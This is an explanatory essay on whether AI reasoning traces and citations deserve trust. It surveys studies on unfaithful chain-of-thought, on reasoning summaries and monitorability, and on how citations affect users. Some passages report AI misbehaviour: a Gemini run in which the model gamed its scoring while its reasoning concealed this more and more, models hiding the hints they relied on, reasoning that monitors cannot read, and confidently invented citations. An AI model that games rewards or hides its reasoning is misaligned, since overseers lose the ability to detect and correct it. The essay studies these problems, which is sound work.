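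METR's experiments show that an unfaithful trace can contain a lot of information about what a model did. A person reading a chatbot's answer would find that information much harder to use than METR's detector did, because the detector had the full trace and careful instructions to look for one specific thing. The problems were also too hard for the models to solve on their own, so the lack of a real solution may have revealed the copying. With the tenant's lease, a model could probably write a plausible argument for either answer, so there might be no gap to notice. METR also points out that it used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

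*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from what steps it took. METR's evidence is very strong on the steps and much weaker on the reasons. The trace about the dream shows exactly how the model got from 8 × 2 to 23, but misleads the reader about where the numbers came from. The paper also argues that monitoring can fail even when the model needs to write its reasoning down.

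People who monitor AI systems for misbehaviour can often accept this limitation. In an OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues consider complete faithfulness unnecessary for most practical purposes, and find that longer reasoning is usually more informative. But the tenant needs to know how much weight to give the answer, while a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong.

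### What users see instead

Unlike the researchers who ran these tests, most users can't read full traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for developers who use Claude through Amazon. The Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary. According to Anthropic's guide from that time, one reason was to prevent misuse, and the first few lines of the summary were more detailed than the rest.

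Developers pay for the full trace whether or not they see it. If they leave out the summary, Anthropic returns an empty field, and the size of the bill may be the only sign of how much reasoning took place. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed what companies disclosed in May 2026, found that OpenAI likewise reported the length of the reasoning. Google displayed its models' thinking beside the response in one of its developer consoles.

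When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on some long tasks, according to OpenAI's documentation as quoted by The Stack.

A summary of a reasoning trace can introduce further errors, because it describes the trace, which may not itself describe what produced the answer. Suppose a model's traces mention a hint in 25% of the cases where the model followed it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, and the summaries keep half of those mentions. Readers would then learn about the hint in one case out of eight. The mention might be a single sentence among thousands of words, and a model told to shorten the text could easily drop it.

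Summaries also tend to lose doubts and abandoned attempts, as happened with R1's integral in Palod and colleagues' experiment. A summary may connect two steps that the trace never connected, which improves the argument but makes the account of the reasoning less accurate. Companies could measure this loss of accuracy by running the hint test on their own models and comparing how often the raw traces and the summaries disclose that the hint was used.

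Keeping raw traces private can be reasonable, however, because a company that displays them has a motive to train them to look good, and such training can make them less honest. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The model sometimes gamed its scoring instead of doing the task properly, and the share of these cases with no mention of the gaming in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, signs of gaming became more common in the solutions, while words related to gaming became rarer in the reasoning. In a comparable run without this pressure, the rate at which the model mentioned gaming stayed about the same throughout.

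The reasoning looked better as the behaviour got worse. This complicates the case for companies publishing raw traces, which may be informative partly because nobody has trained models to write them for an audience.

Training can also encourage reasoning that carries more information about a model's output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for such reasoning. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In ordinary models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

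### Models that need to write less

METR's argument is most convincing when a model can't do the task without written reasoning, and by late 2026 this was true of fewer tasks. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a different set of tasks, but allows for anything from 8 minutes to an hour.

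Many questions people ask chatbots would take a knowledgeable person less time than that. If a model can answer them without a scratchpad, it doesn't have to write out the steps that led to its answer, so there is less reason to expect the scratchpad to contain them. The scratchpad might still be accurate.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They found that better initial training improved what models could do without writing anything down, and that some later training gave models more control over what their reasoning traces contained. The team calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what an AI is doing.

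AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, also finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Both are mainly about using monitors to catch AI agents that misbehave. But those monitors often have access to the full reasoning, so someone who sees only a summary is unlikely to do better.

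### How much a good-looking trace is worth

Readers who can't check an answer themselves have to take the trace as the model's own account of how it reached that answer. The hint tests suggest that they can learn much more from a trace that mentions an influence on the answer than from one that mentions none.

Some invented numbers show how little that absence is worth. Suppose a user asks a model yes-or-no questions and includes a guess each time, which is right half the time. The model adopts the guess in 20% of cases without considering the question. In the rest, it works out its own answer and is right 90% of the time. The user wants to know how often the guess is right when the model agrees with it:

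- If the model never adopted guesses, the figure would be 90%.
- Because it sometimes does, the figure is about 77%.
- If a quarter of the traces with an adopted guess admit it, and the user ignores those answers, the figure for the remaining answers is about 79%.

Reading every trace recovers only about 2 of the 13 lost percentage points, and reading a summary that left out some of the admissions would recover fewer. The user could recover all 13 by asking the question again in a new conversation, without the guess.

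## How citations change trust in AI answers

A reader who can't check a model's displayed reasoning has no independent evidence that it is right. A citation lets the reader compare the answer with a page that someone else wrote. But a link can also reassure people who never open it, as logos and links do in news.

Three experiments from 2025 tested how people respond to citations in AI answers, and each varied something different:

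- Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, varied how many citations an answer had and whether they were relevant.
- Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, varied whether an answer had references and whether they were valid, while the text of the answer stayed the same.
- Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links.

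Only the last of these designs can show whether citations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### Relevant and random citations

Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations played no part in producing the answers. The researchers' system entered each finished answer into Google and attached one or five of the top results as bracketed numbers, which showed a web address when the mouse moved over them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the system instead used addresses from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon could cite a page about mortgages.

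| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Five citations did not raise trust detectably more than one, as the difference of 0.07 between them was well within chance.

According to the paper's abstract, the increase held "even when the citations were random". Its regression estimates an effect of +0.394 for having a citation and −0.268 for that citation being random. Taken at face value, these estimates put answers with random citations 0.126 points above answers with none. The averages in the table suggest a larger advantage, of about 0.26. The paper tests neither figure, and the margin of error is at least 0.2 points either way. Its closest comparison is between answers with no citations and answers whose random citations people had inspected. The inspected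 ones scored slightly lower (7.55 against 7.73), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A better argument for the claim is that people never uncovered the source's address for about nine in ten of the answers with citations. They saw only a bracketed number, which looks the same whether the citation is relevant or random. If citations raised trust in those answers, random ones must have raised it too.

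Because people inspected so few citations, it is hard to explain why they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. A random citation could lower someone's trust only after they had seen its address. The inspected answers with random citations scored about 0.7 points below the likely average for valid ones, but there were so few that they would account for only about 0.07 points of the 0.27-point gap. The researchers also did not find that people trusted later answers less after inspecting a random citation. Part of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the two groups of people, especially as the regression treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

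### Why people who checked trusted the answer less

People inspected citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.77%. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 inspected at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 people shown one. These figures overstate how much people checked, because "inspecting" only meant moving the mouse over a citation's number. Some people may have done this by accident, which is more likely with five numbers than with one.

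People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they inspected. They may have inspected those answers because they already doubted them, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues also interpret the result as doubt leading to checking, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. Their regression accordingly uses trust to predict checking. The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* found a similar pattern.

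Checking could also have lowered trust by revealing an irrelevant address, or an odd-looking answer could have caused both the low rating and the check. The data can't separate these explanations because nobody rated an answer before inspecting its citations. An experimenter could separate them by asking a random half of participants to open the citations before rating the answer.

If trust in the answers fell in such an experiment, that would be a good result only if wrong answers have bad citations more often than right ones do. Ding and colleagues didn't record which of ChatGPT's answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

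### Broken links in unchanged answers

Li and Aral recruited 4,927 American adults and showed them nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The topics included gun control, inflation and vaccines. Six groups of about 800 people read the same text presented in different ways. One group saw a plain AI answer, another saw clickable references, and a third saw coloured highlighting on some claims.

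People rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. People also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References, against a plain AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One invalid reference, against all valid | −0.021 | −0.008 |
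| Highlighting, against a plain AI answer | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only doubtful claims highlighted, against doubtful and well-supported ones | −0.338 | −0.490 |

References raised the trust and sharing ratings by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The main analysis gave p < 0.001 for these effects, partly because it treated each person's nine ratings as independent. In a stricter check, the researchers repeatedly reshuffled people between groups and counted how often chance produced an effect as large. This gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, so the effects are probably real but less certain than the main analysis suggests.

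To test invalid references, the researchers replaced one link in each of three randomly chosen answers per person with a link that was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. Neither kind made a significant difference. The 95% interval for the effect on trust runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so one bad link could still have cancelled about half the benefit of having references.

The paper concludes that references raise trust even when they are invalid or broken. But every altered answer in the test also had valid references, so the test doesn't show whether people would trust an answer more if all its references were bad.

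The text also stayed the same, so breaking a link didn't make the answer less accurate, and people who kept trusting the answer weren't necessarily wrong. But their trust in the support for it was unwarranted, because that trust didn't fall when some of the support disappeared. Most people probably never found out that links were broken. Those who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made an extra click on about one page in three, and some of those clicks may not have been on a reference.

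Two of Google's original answers contained mistakes. Its answer on how governments fight *inflation* included cutting taxes and increasing government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three subjects on which references significantly raised trust. The source seems to have made people trust the answer more, even though its title would have exposed the mistake. This is a single example, and references had no significant effect on trust in the other faulty answer, which was about vaccines.

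References raised trust most among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. If these people are also less likely to notice a bad source, references raise trust most among the people who are easiest to mislead.

### Highlighting doubtful claims

The highlighting was green where Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Overall, highlighting lowered trust by more than references raised it.

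Li and Aral say that trust fell both for answers marked in green and orange and for answers marked only in orange. But if people saw the two versions about equally often, the figures in the table imply that trust barely fell for answers with both colours and fell by about a third of a point for those with only orange. No group saw only green, so the experiment can't show whether marking well-supported claims raises trust.

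Some of the loss of trust may have been warranted, because the researchers had marked claims in orange when other web pages contradicted them. But people rated each answer as a whole, so it isn't clear whether they doubted the orange claims or just liked the answer less.

### When half the answers are wrong

Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

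The discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

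Explanations raised acceptance of Theta's right answers by 11 points and of its wrong answers by 4.6 points. They mostly made people more willing to accept any answer Theta gave. The small rise in d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, could easily be due to chance.

Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, while people's bias toward accepting answers changed little. In the paper's regression, the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). This is much better evidence that sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones than the experiments provide for reasoning traces. Still, people who saw sources accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

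Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by another 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. By the earlier break-even formula, if an AI is right 95% of the time, the explanation is worth adding as long as the harm from accepting a wrong answer is less than about 14 times the benefit of accepting a right one. If the AI is right half the time, the harm must be less than about three quarters of the benefit.

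### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In the one about Brazil, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans lived there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

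Visible contradictions helped, but about seven in ten people still accepted the wrong answer. The contradictions arose naturally when ChatGPT argued for a wrong answer. This makes them realistic, but it also limited them to three questions, which may have been easier than the others.

### What happened when people opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. Overall, participants opened a source for about a quarter of those answers. In the team's earlier study, 16 people thought aloud while a researcher watched, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time.

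| Sources | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 |
| Shown but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |
| Opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |

People who opened a source were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also took about twice as long over the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. But they chose whether to open it, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of person who checks. The experiment by Ding and colleagues has the same problem, though there checking was associated with lower ratings rather than better decisions.

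Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have skimmed the page, opened one that didn't settle the question, or failed to find the relevant passage.

When people saw sources but didn't open them, they accepted wrong answers 4.7 percentage points less often than when there were no sources. This drop could be due to chance. If it is real, seeing a web address such as the CIA World Factbook's may have reminded people that the question had a definite answer.

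### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked for ratings, as did Li and Aral. Kim and colleagues also recorded which answers people accepted, and their ratings were similar to those in the other two experiments. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90. Yet the same people accepted fewer of Theta's wrong answers when it gave sources. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that sources make people too trusting.

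Sources also made people less likely to want to ask Theta a follow-up question. The share who wanted to fell from 65.3% to 47.1% for wrong answers and further, from 71.4% to 34.4%, for right ones. The BBC's logo had a similar effect on WhatsApp users.

The quality of the linked pages also matters. In the Theta experiment, the pages were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. The researchers found the pages for wrong answers by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why the wrong answer was correct, yet the pages often contradicted it. Opening a link therefore gave people evidence that could help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which a random or broken link can't do. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

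People also had more reason to check because they had to find the right answer, they couldn't search the web themselves, and a page with two population figures could settle the question. A reader is unlikely to find out whether gun control reduces crime by opening one page.

These results are compatible because seeing a citation can make an answer seem slightly better whether or not it is right, while reading an accurate source can help the minority who do so. That minority may be tiny in everyday use. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research study in which people clicked a source in Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits.

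### Later evidence on links that people don't open

Another large experiment suggests that merely showing sources has little effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons below the answer, but participants couldn't open them. Average accuracy ratings didn't differ significantly between any of the displays, including a plain answer with no sources or other indicators. Trust was higher with source icons than with a percentage showing the AI's confidence, but not significantly higher than with the plain answer.

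People in this experiment could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, although one wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Once the researchers revealed which answers were right, trust depended almost entirely on whether the answer was right, and the display no longer had an effect.

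People may respond more strongly to citations when they compare answers side by side. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes between pairs of AI search answers and found that people preferred answers with more citations. Citations that were irrelevant to the claim counted for almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. But *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found that people preferred answers whose citations were relevant and correctly matched to the text. Perhaps people who ask about research papers are more used to checking references. Neither study randomly assigned citations to answers, so the preferred answers may also have been better in other ways.

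The effect of citations on trust also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective.

Making citations easier to see doesn't necessarily get people to read them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four citation layouts with 394 people. The more visible layouts led people to hover over sources much more often, but they rarely clicked in any of the four. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser, found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel they needed to check them. Those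 who did check often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so they might have repeated its mistakes.

### Putting the evidence beside the claim

Some newer designs show evidence without sending people to another page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations for claims about data, such as how often one event follows another. Each citation opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis behind the claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims seem less accurate in another. They also helped people recognize incorrect claims better than computer code did, probably because the code was harder to read. This agrees with the Theta experiment, where the evidence could also contradict a wrong answer.

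*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly compared evidence with explanations. An AI had extracted details from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place, and about 30% of the details shown to participants were wrong. Some people checked them against the full article, some against the three most relevant paragraphs, and some against an AI-generated explanation of why each detail was supposedly right.

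The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People who saw the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as people who saw the full article, but people who saw the explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. The explanations should have earned little trust, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was incorrect instead, yet people who saw the explanations still caught fewer errors than people who saw the full article. The paragraphs may not work as well for complex answers, for which the researchers think the full article may be safer.

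Showing more evidence can also change how much people say they trust an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that breaks an answer about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI with the tool (by 0.44 standard deviations), but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

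## Whether AI citations support the answer and whether people open them

When people in the Theta experiment opened a source, they found a real page about their question. Users of commercial AI systems can't count on that. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union's project checked AI answers about the news, and they found citations failing in four ways:

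- The page doesn't exist. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced convincing links to pages that never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed stories.
- The page exists but doesn't state the claim. Perplexity answered that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal. The Tagesschau page it cited contains no such description.
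- The page states the claim but is unreliable. An answer from Perplexity about why people hate Tesla drew on a satirical column, with nothing to show that it was satire.
- The claim has no citation. Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source. Because other parts of the answer cited Canada's CBC, its reviewer feared that people would think the names came from there too.

Readers can spot a dead link with one click, but they have to read a page to see whether it states the claim, and they have to know something about its publisher to judge whether it is reliable.

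### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. *Citation recall* is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Each sentence counts as one statement, unless it makes no claim about the world.

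Take an invented five-sentence answer about a museum, with links to pages A to D.

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages state |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1986. | A | The opening year |
| It has 12 rooms and a café. | B, C | B mentions the rooms, C the café |
| Entry is free on Sundays. | A | Nothing about entry |
| It closed in 2019 and reopened in 2021. | D | Only the closure |
| It is the region's most popular museum. | None | |

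Citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

The answer has five citations, counting page A twice. The citation for the opening year supports its sentence. Pages B and C each support half of another sentence, and Liu and colleagues count both because together they support the whole sentence and neither does alone. Page D also supports half a sentence, but it doesn't count because no other cited page supports the rest. Precision is therefore 3 out of 5, or 60%.

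An answer that cited only page A for the opening year would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision.

Neither measure depends on whether the answer is true. If page A gave the wrong opening year, both scores would stay the same.

### Citations added after the answer

People tend to assume that a cited page is where the claim came from. But a system can also work in this order:

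1. The model generates an answer from patterns in its training data.
2. A program splits the answer into claims and searches the web for each one.
3. The program picks the page that best matches each claim and adds a link to it.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of this approach with systems that produce citations while generating the text. The comparison found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how often the citations are correct.

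A citation added after the answer is written resembles an after-the-fact explanation. It can be good evidence for the claim, and someone who only wants to know when a museum opened needn't care whether the model processed the page. But a search for pages that match a claim will tend to favour pages that agree with it. If the claim is a popular myth, the program may find a site that repeats the myth and pass over one that debunks it. The link is also weaker evidence for the rest of the answer, because the next sentence may have come from anywhere, whereas if the model had summarized the page, finding one sentence there would be some reason to believe the next.

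Even when an AI searches before answering, its answer may not follow its sources. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, gives the example of someone who asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's AI summary linked to the hall's website, which lists him, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

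Outsiders usually can't tell which pages shaped an answer. Even a full log of an AI's searches may not be enough, because such logs often don't show which source supports which claim (*From Fluent to Verifiable*, 2026).

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in early 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human raters then compared the answers with the cited pages and scored how helpful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

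| System | Recall | Precision | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Raters found YouChat the most helpful, although its citations were the worst. Across the four systems, citation precision and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only four systems, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least that strong about 4% of the time.

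A plausible reason for this, though, is that Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which made its citations precise but its answers less useful. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

These rates are now history. Neeva closed its search engine later in 2023, and AI search has since moved to newer models.

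### Links that lead nowhere

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Grok 3 linked to an error page in 154 of its 200 queries.

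ChatGPT misidentified the article in 134 of its 200 responses, yet it expressed doubt in only 15 of the 200 and never declined to answer. The researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace. Few people use AI search to identify an excerpt, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, but a tool that couldn't find the article could have declined to answer.

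A link can be broken because the model invented the page or because a real page has disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two cases by looking up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the page as invented.

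One paper tested ten AI systems, including two research agents, which run many searches and produce a long report. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% led to pages that had apparently never existed. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of these invented pages. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, and about two thirds of its broken links had once worked. The paper describes its rates of invented pages as lower bounds, but it would also count a real page as invented if the web archive had never saved it, which pushes the rates up.

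Failure rates also varied by subject. In a second set of questions, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed on mathematics and 17.4% on healthcare and medicine.

Software can fix most broken links. When Rao and colleagues let models test their own links and replace the broken ones, the share that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies could add the same check to these models' successors. But the software only tests whether a page loads, so an answer whose links all work can still cite pages that don't support it, and a reader who only checks that the links open won't notice.

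### Pages that don't state the claim

The EBU study's main results cover 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18%. Many of Gemini's problems were missing citations, as 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page.

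Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This may have led Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't cited, which happened in 54% of its answers. Most people don't make that request, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references it checked as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

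The New York Times commissioned a newer test from Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building AI fact-checkers. Oumi ran 4,326 difficult factual questions through Google and used AI models to judge whether each summary was correct and whether the cited text supported every claim in it.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 85% | 91% |
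| Right answers without full support | 37% | 56% |

The answers became more accurate while their citations became worse. By early 2026, only 39% of the summaries were both right and fully supported.

An unsupported claim is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Right answers without full support made up about 51% of all the summaries (56% of the 91% that were right), and wrong answers made up 9%. Even if every wrong answer also contained an unsupported claim, a reader who rejected every summary with an unsupported claim would be rejecting a right answer about 85% of the time.

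Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that the answer key contained errors. Oumi's standard for support was also strict. A summary failed if even one minor detail lacked support, and Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page didn't count.

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents. Another AI model judged whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows five of the models.

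| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Nearly all the links worked and most led to a page about the right subject, so these citations would look fine at a glance. But for four of the five models, the cited page supported the claim only about half the time.

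As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the report's claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The starting figures may be imprecise, because a report based on two calls can't cite much. Still, a long report with dozens of links looks more thorough than a short one, even though its citations were less likely to support its claims here.

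The rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A link meant only for the last sentence would then count as failing to support the others.

Newer models didn't always cite better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. These audits don't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4, which were released later. Their citations may not have improved along with their answers.

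*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, which tested whether sources supported the medical statements in AI answers. Here, too, the sources did not always fully support the statements, even when the links worked and the model had looked up documents before answering.

### Pages that state the claim but are unreliable

The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a South Dakota championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI summary ranked him first and cited his win. The summary matched the page exactly, so this citation would count fully towards both precision and recall.

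In September 2026, NewsGuard reported on 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard benefits from such findings because it sells reliability labels. A partisan site can also report a fact correctly, but a reader who didn't recognize these sites would probably have taken them for ordinary local papers.

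That month, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders also found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media, as Euronews reported in *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

NPR and NewsGuard got more encouraging results when they tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. So a citation's value depends partly on which product supplies it.

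A reputable page can also be the wrong source for the reader's question. For example, a trial in adults may support a sentence about a drug's dose but still mislead a parent who is asking about a child.

### How often people open the sources

The best evidence on everyday use comes from the Pew Research Center, which analysed browsing records shared by 900 American adults. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives the main results from nearly 69,000 searches. People clicked an ordinary search result 15% of the time when there was no summary and 8% when there was one. They clicked a source inside the summary about 1% of the time.

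The summaries may not have caused the whole drop from 15% to 8%, because Google doesn't show them at random. They may appear more often for simple questions, which people are less likely to pursue anyway. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it is only a rough measure of checking, since some people click to read more and others may check a summary against the ordinary results below it.

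By contrast, Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Both figures could be true, because this one is a share of users and Pew's 1% is a share of visits. Someone who opens one link in a hundred answers can honestly say that they click through. People may also open more links in a chatbot than on a search page, or overstate how often they do it.

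People inspected sources more often in the experiments, for about a quarter of answers with Theta and a tenth with ChatGPT, but they knew that researchers were studying them.

### How many errors this catches

Suppose that 5% of an AI's answers are wrong, that readers open a source for 10% of answers, and that opening one exposes half of the errors. Of 10,000 answers:

1. 500 are wrong.
2. Readers open a source for 50 of those.
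3. They discover the error in 25.

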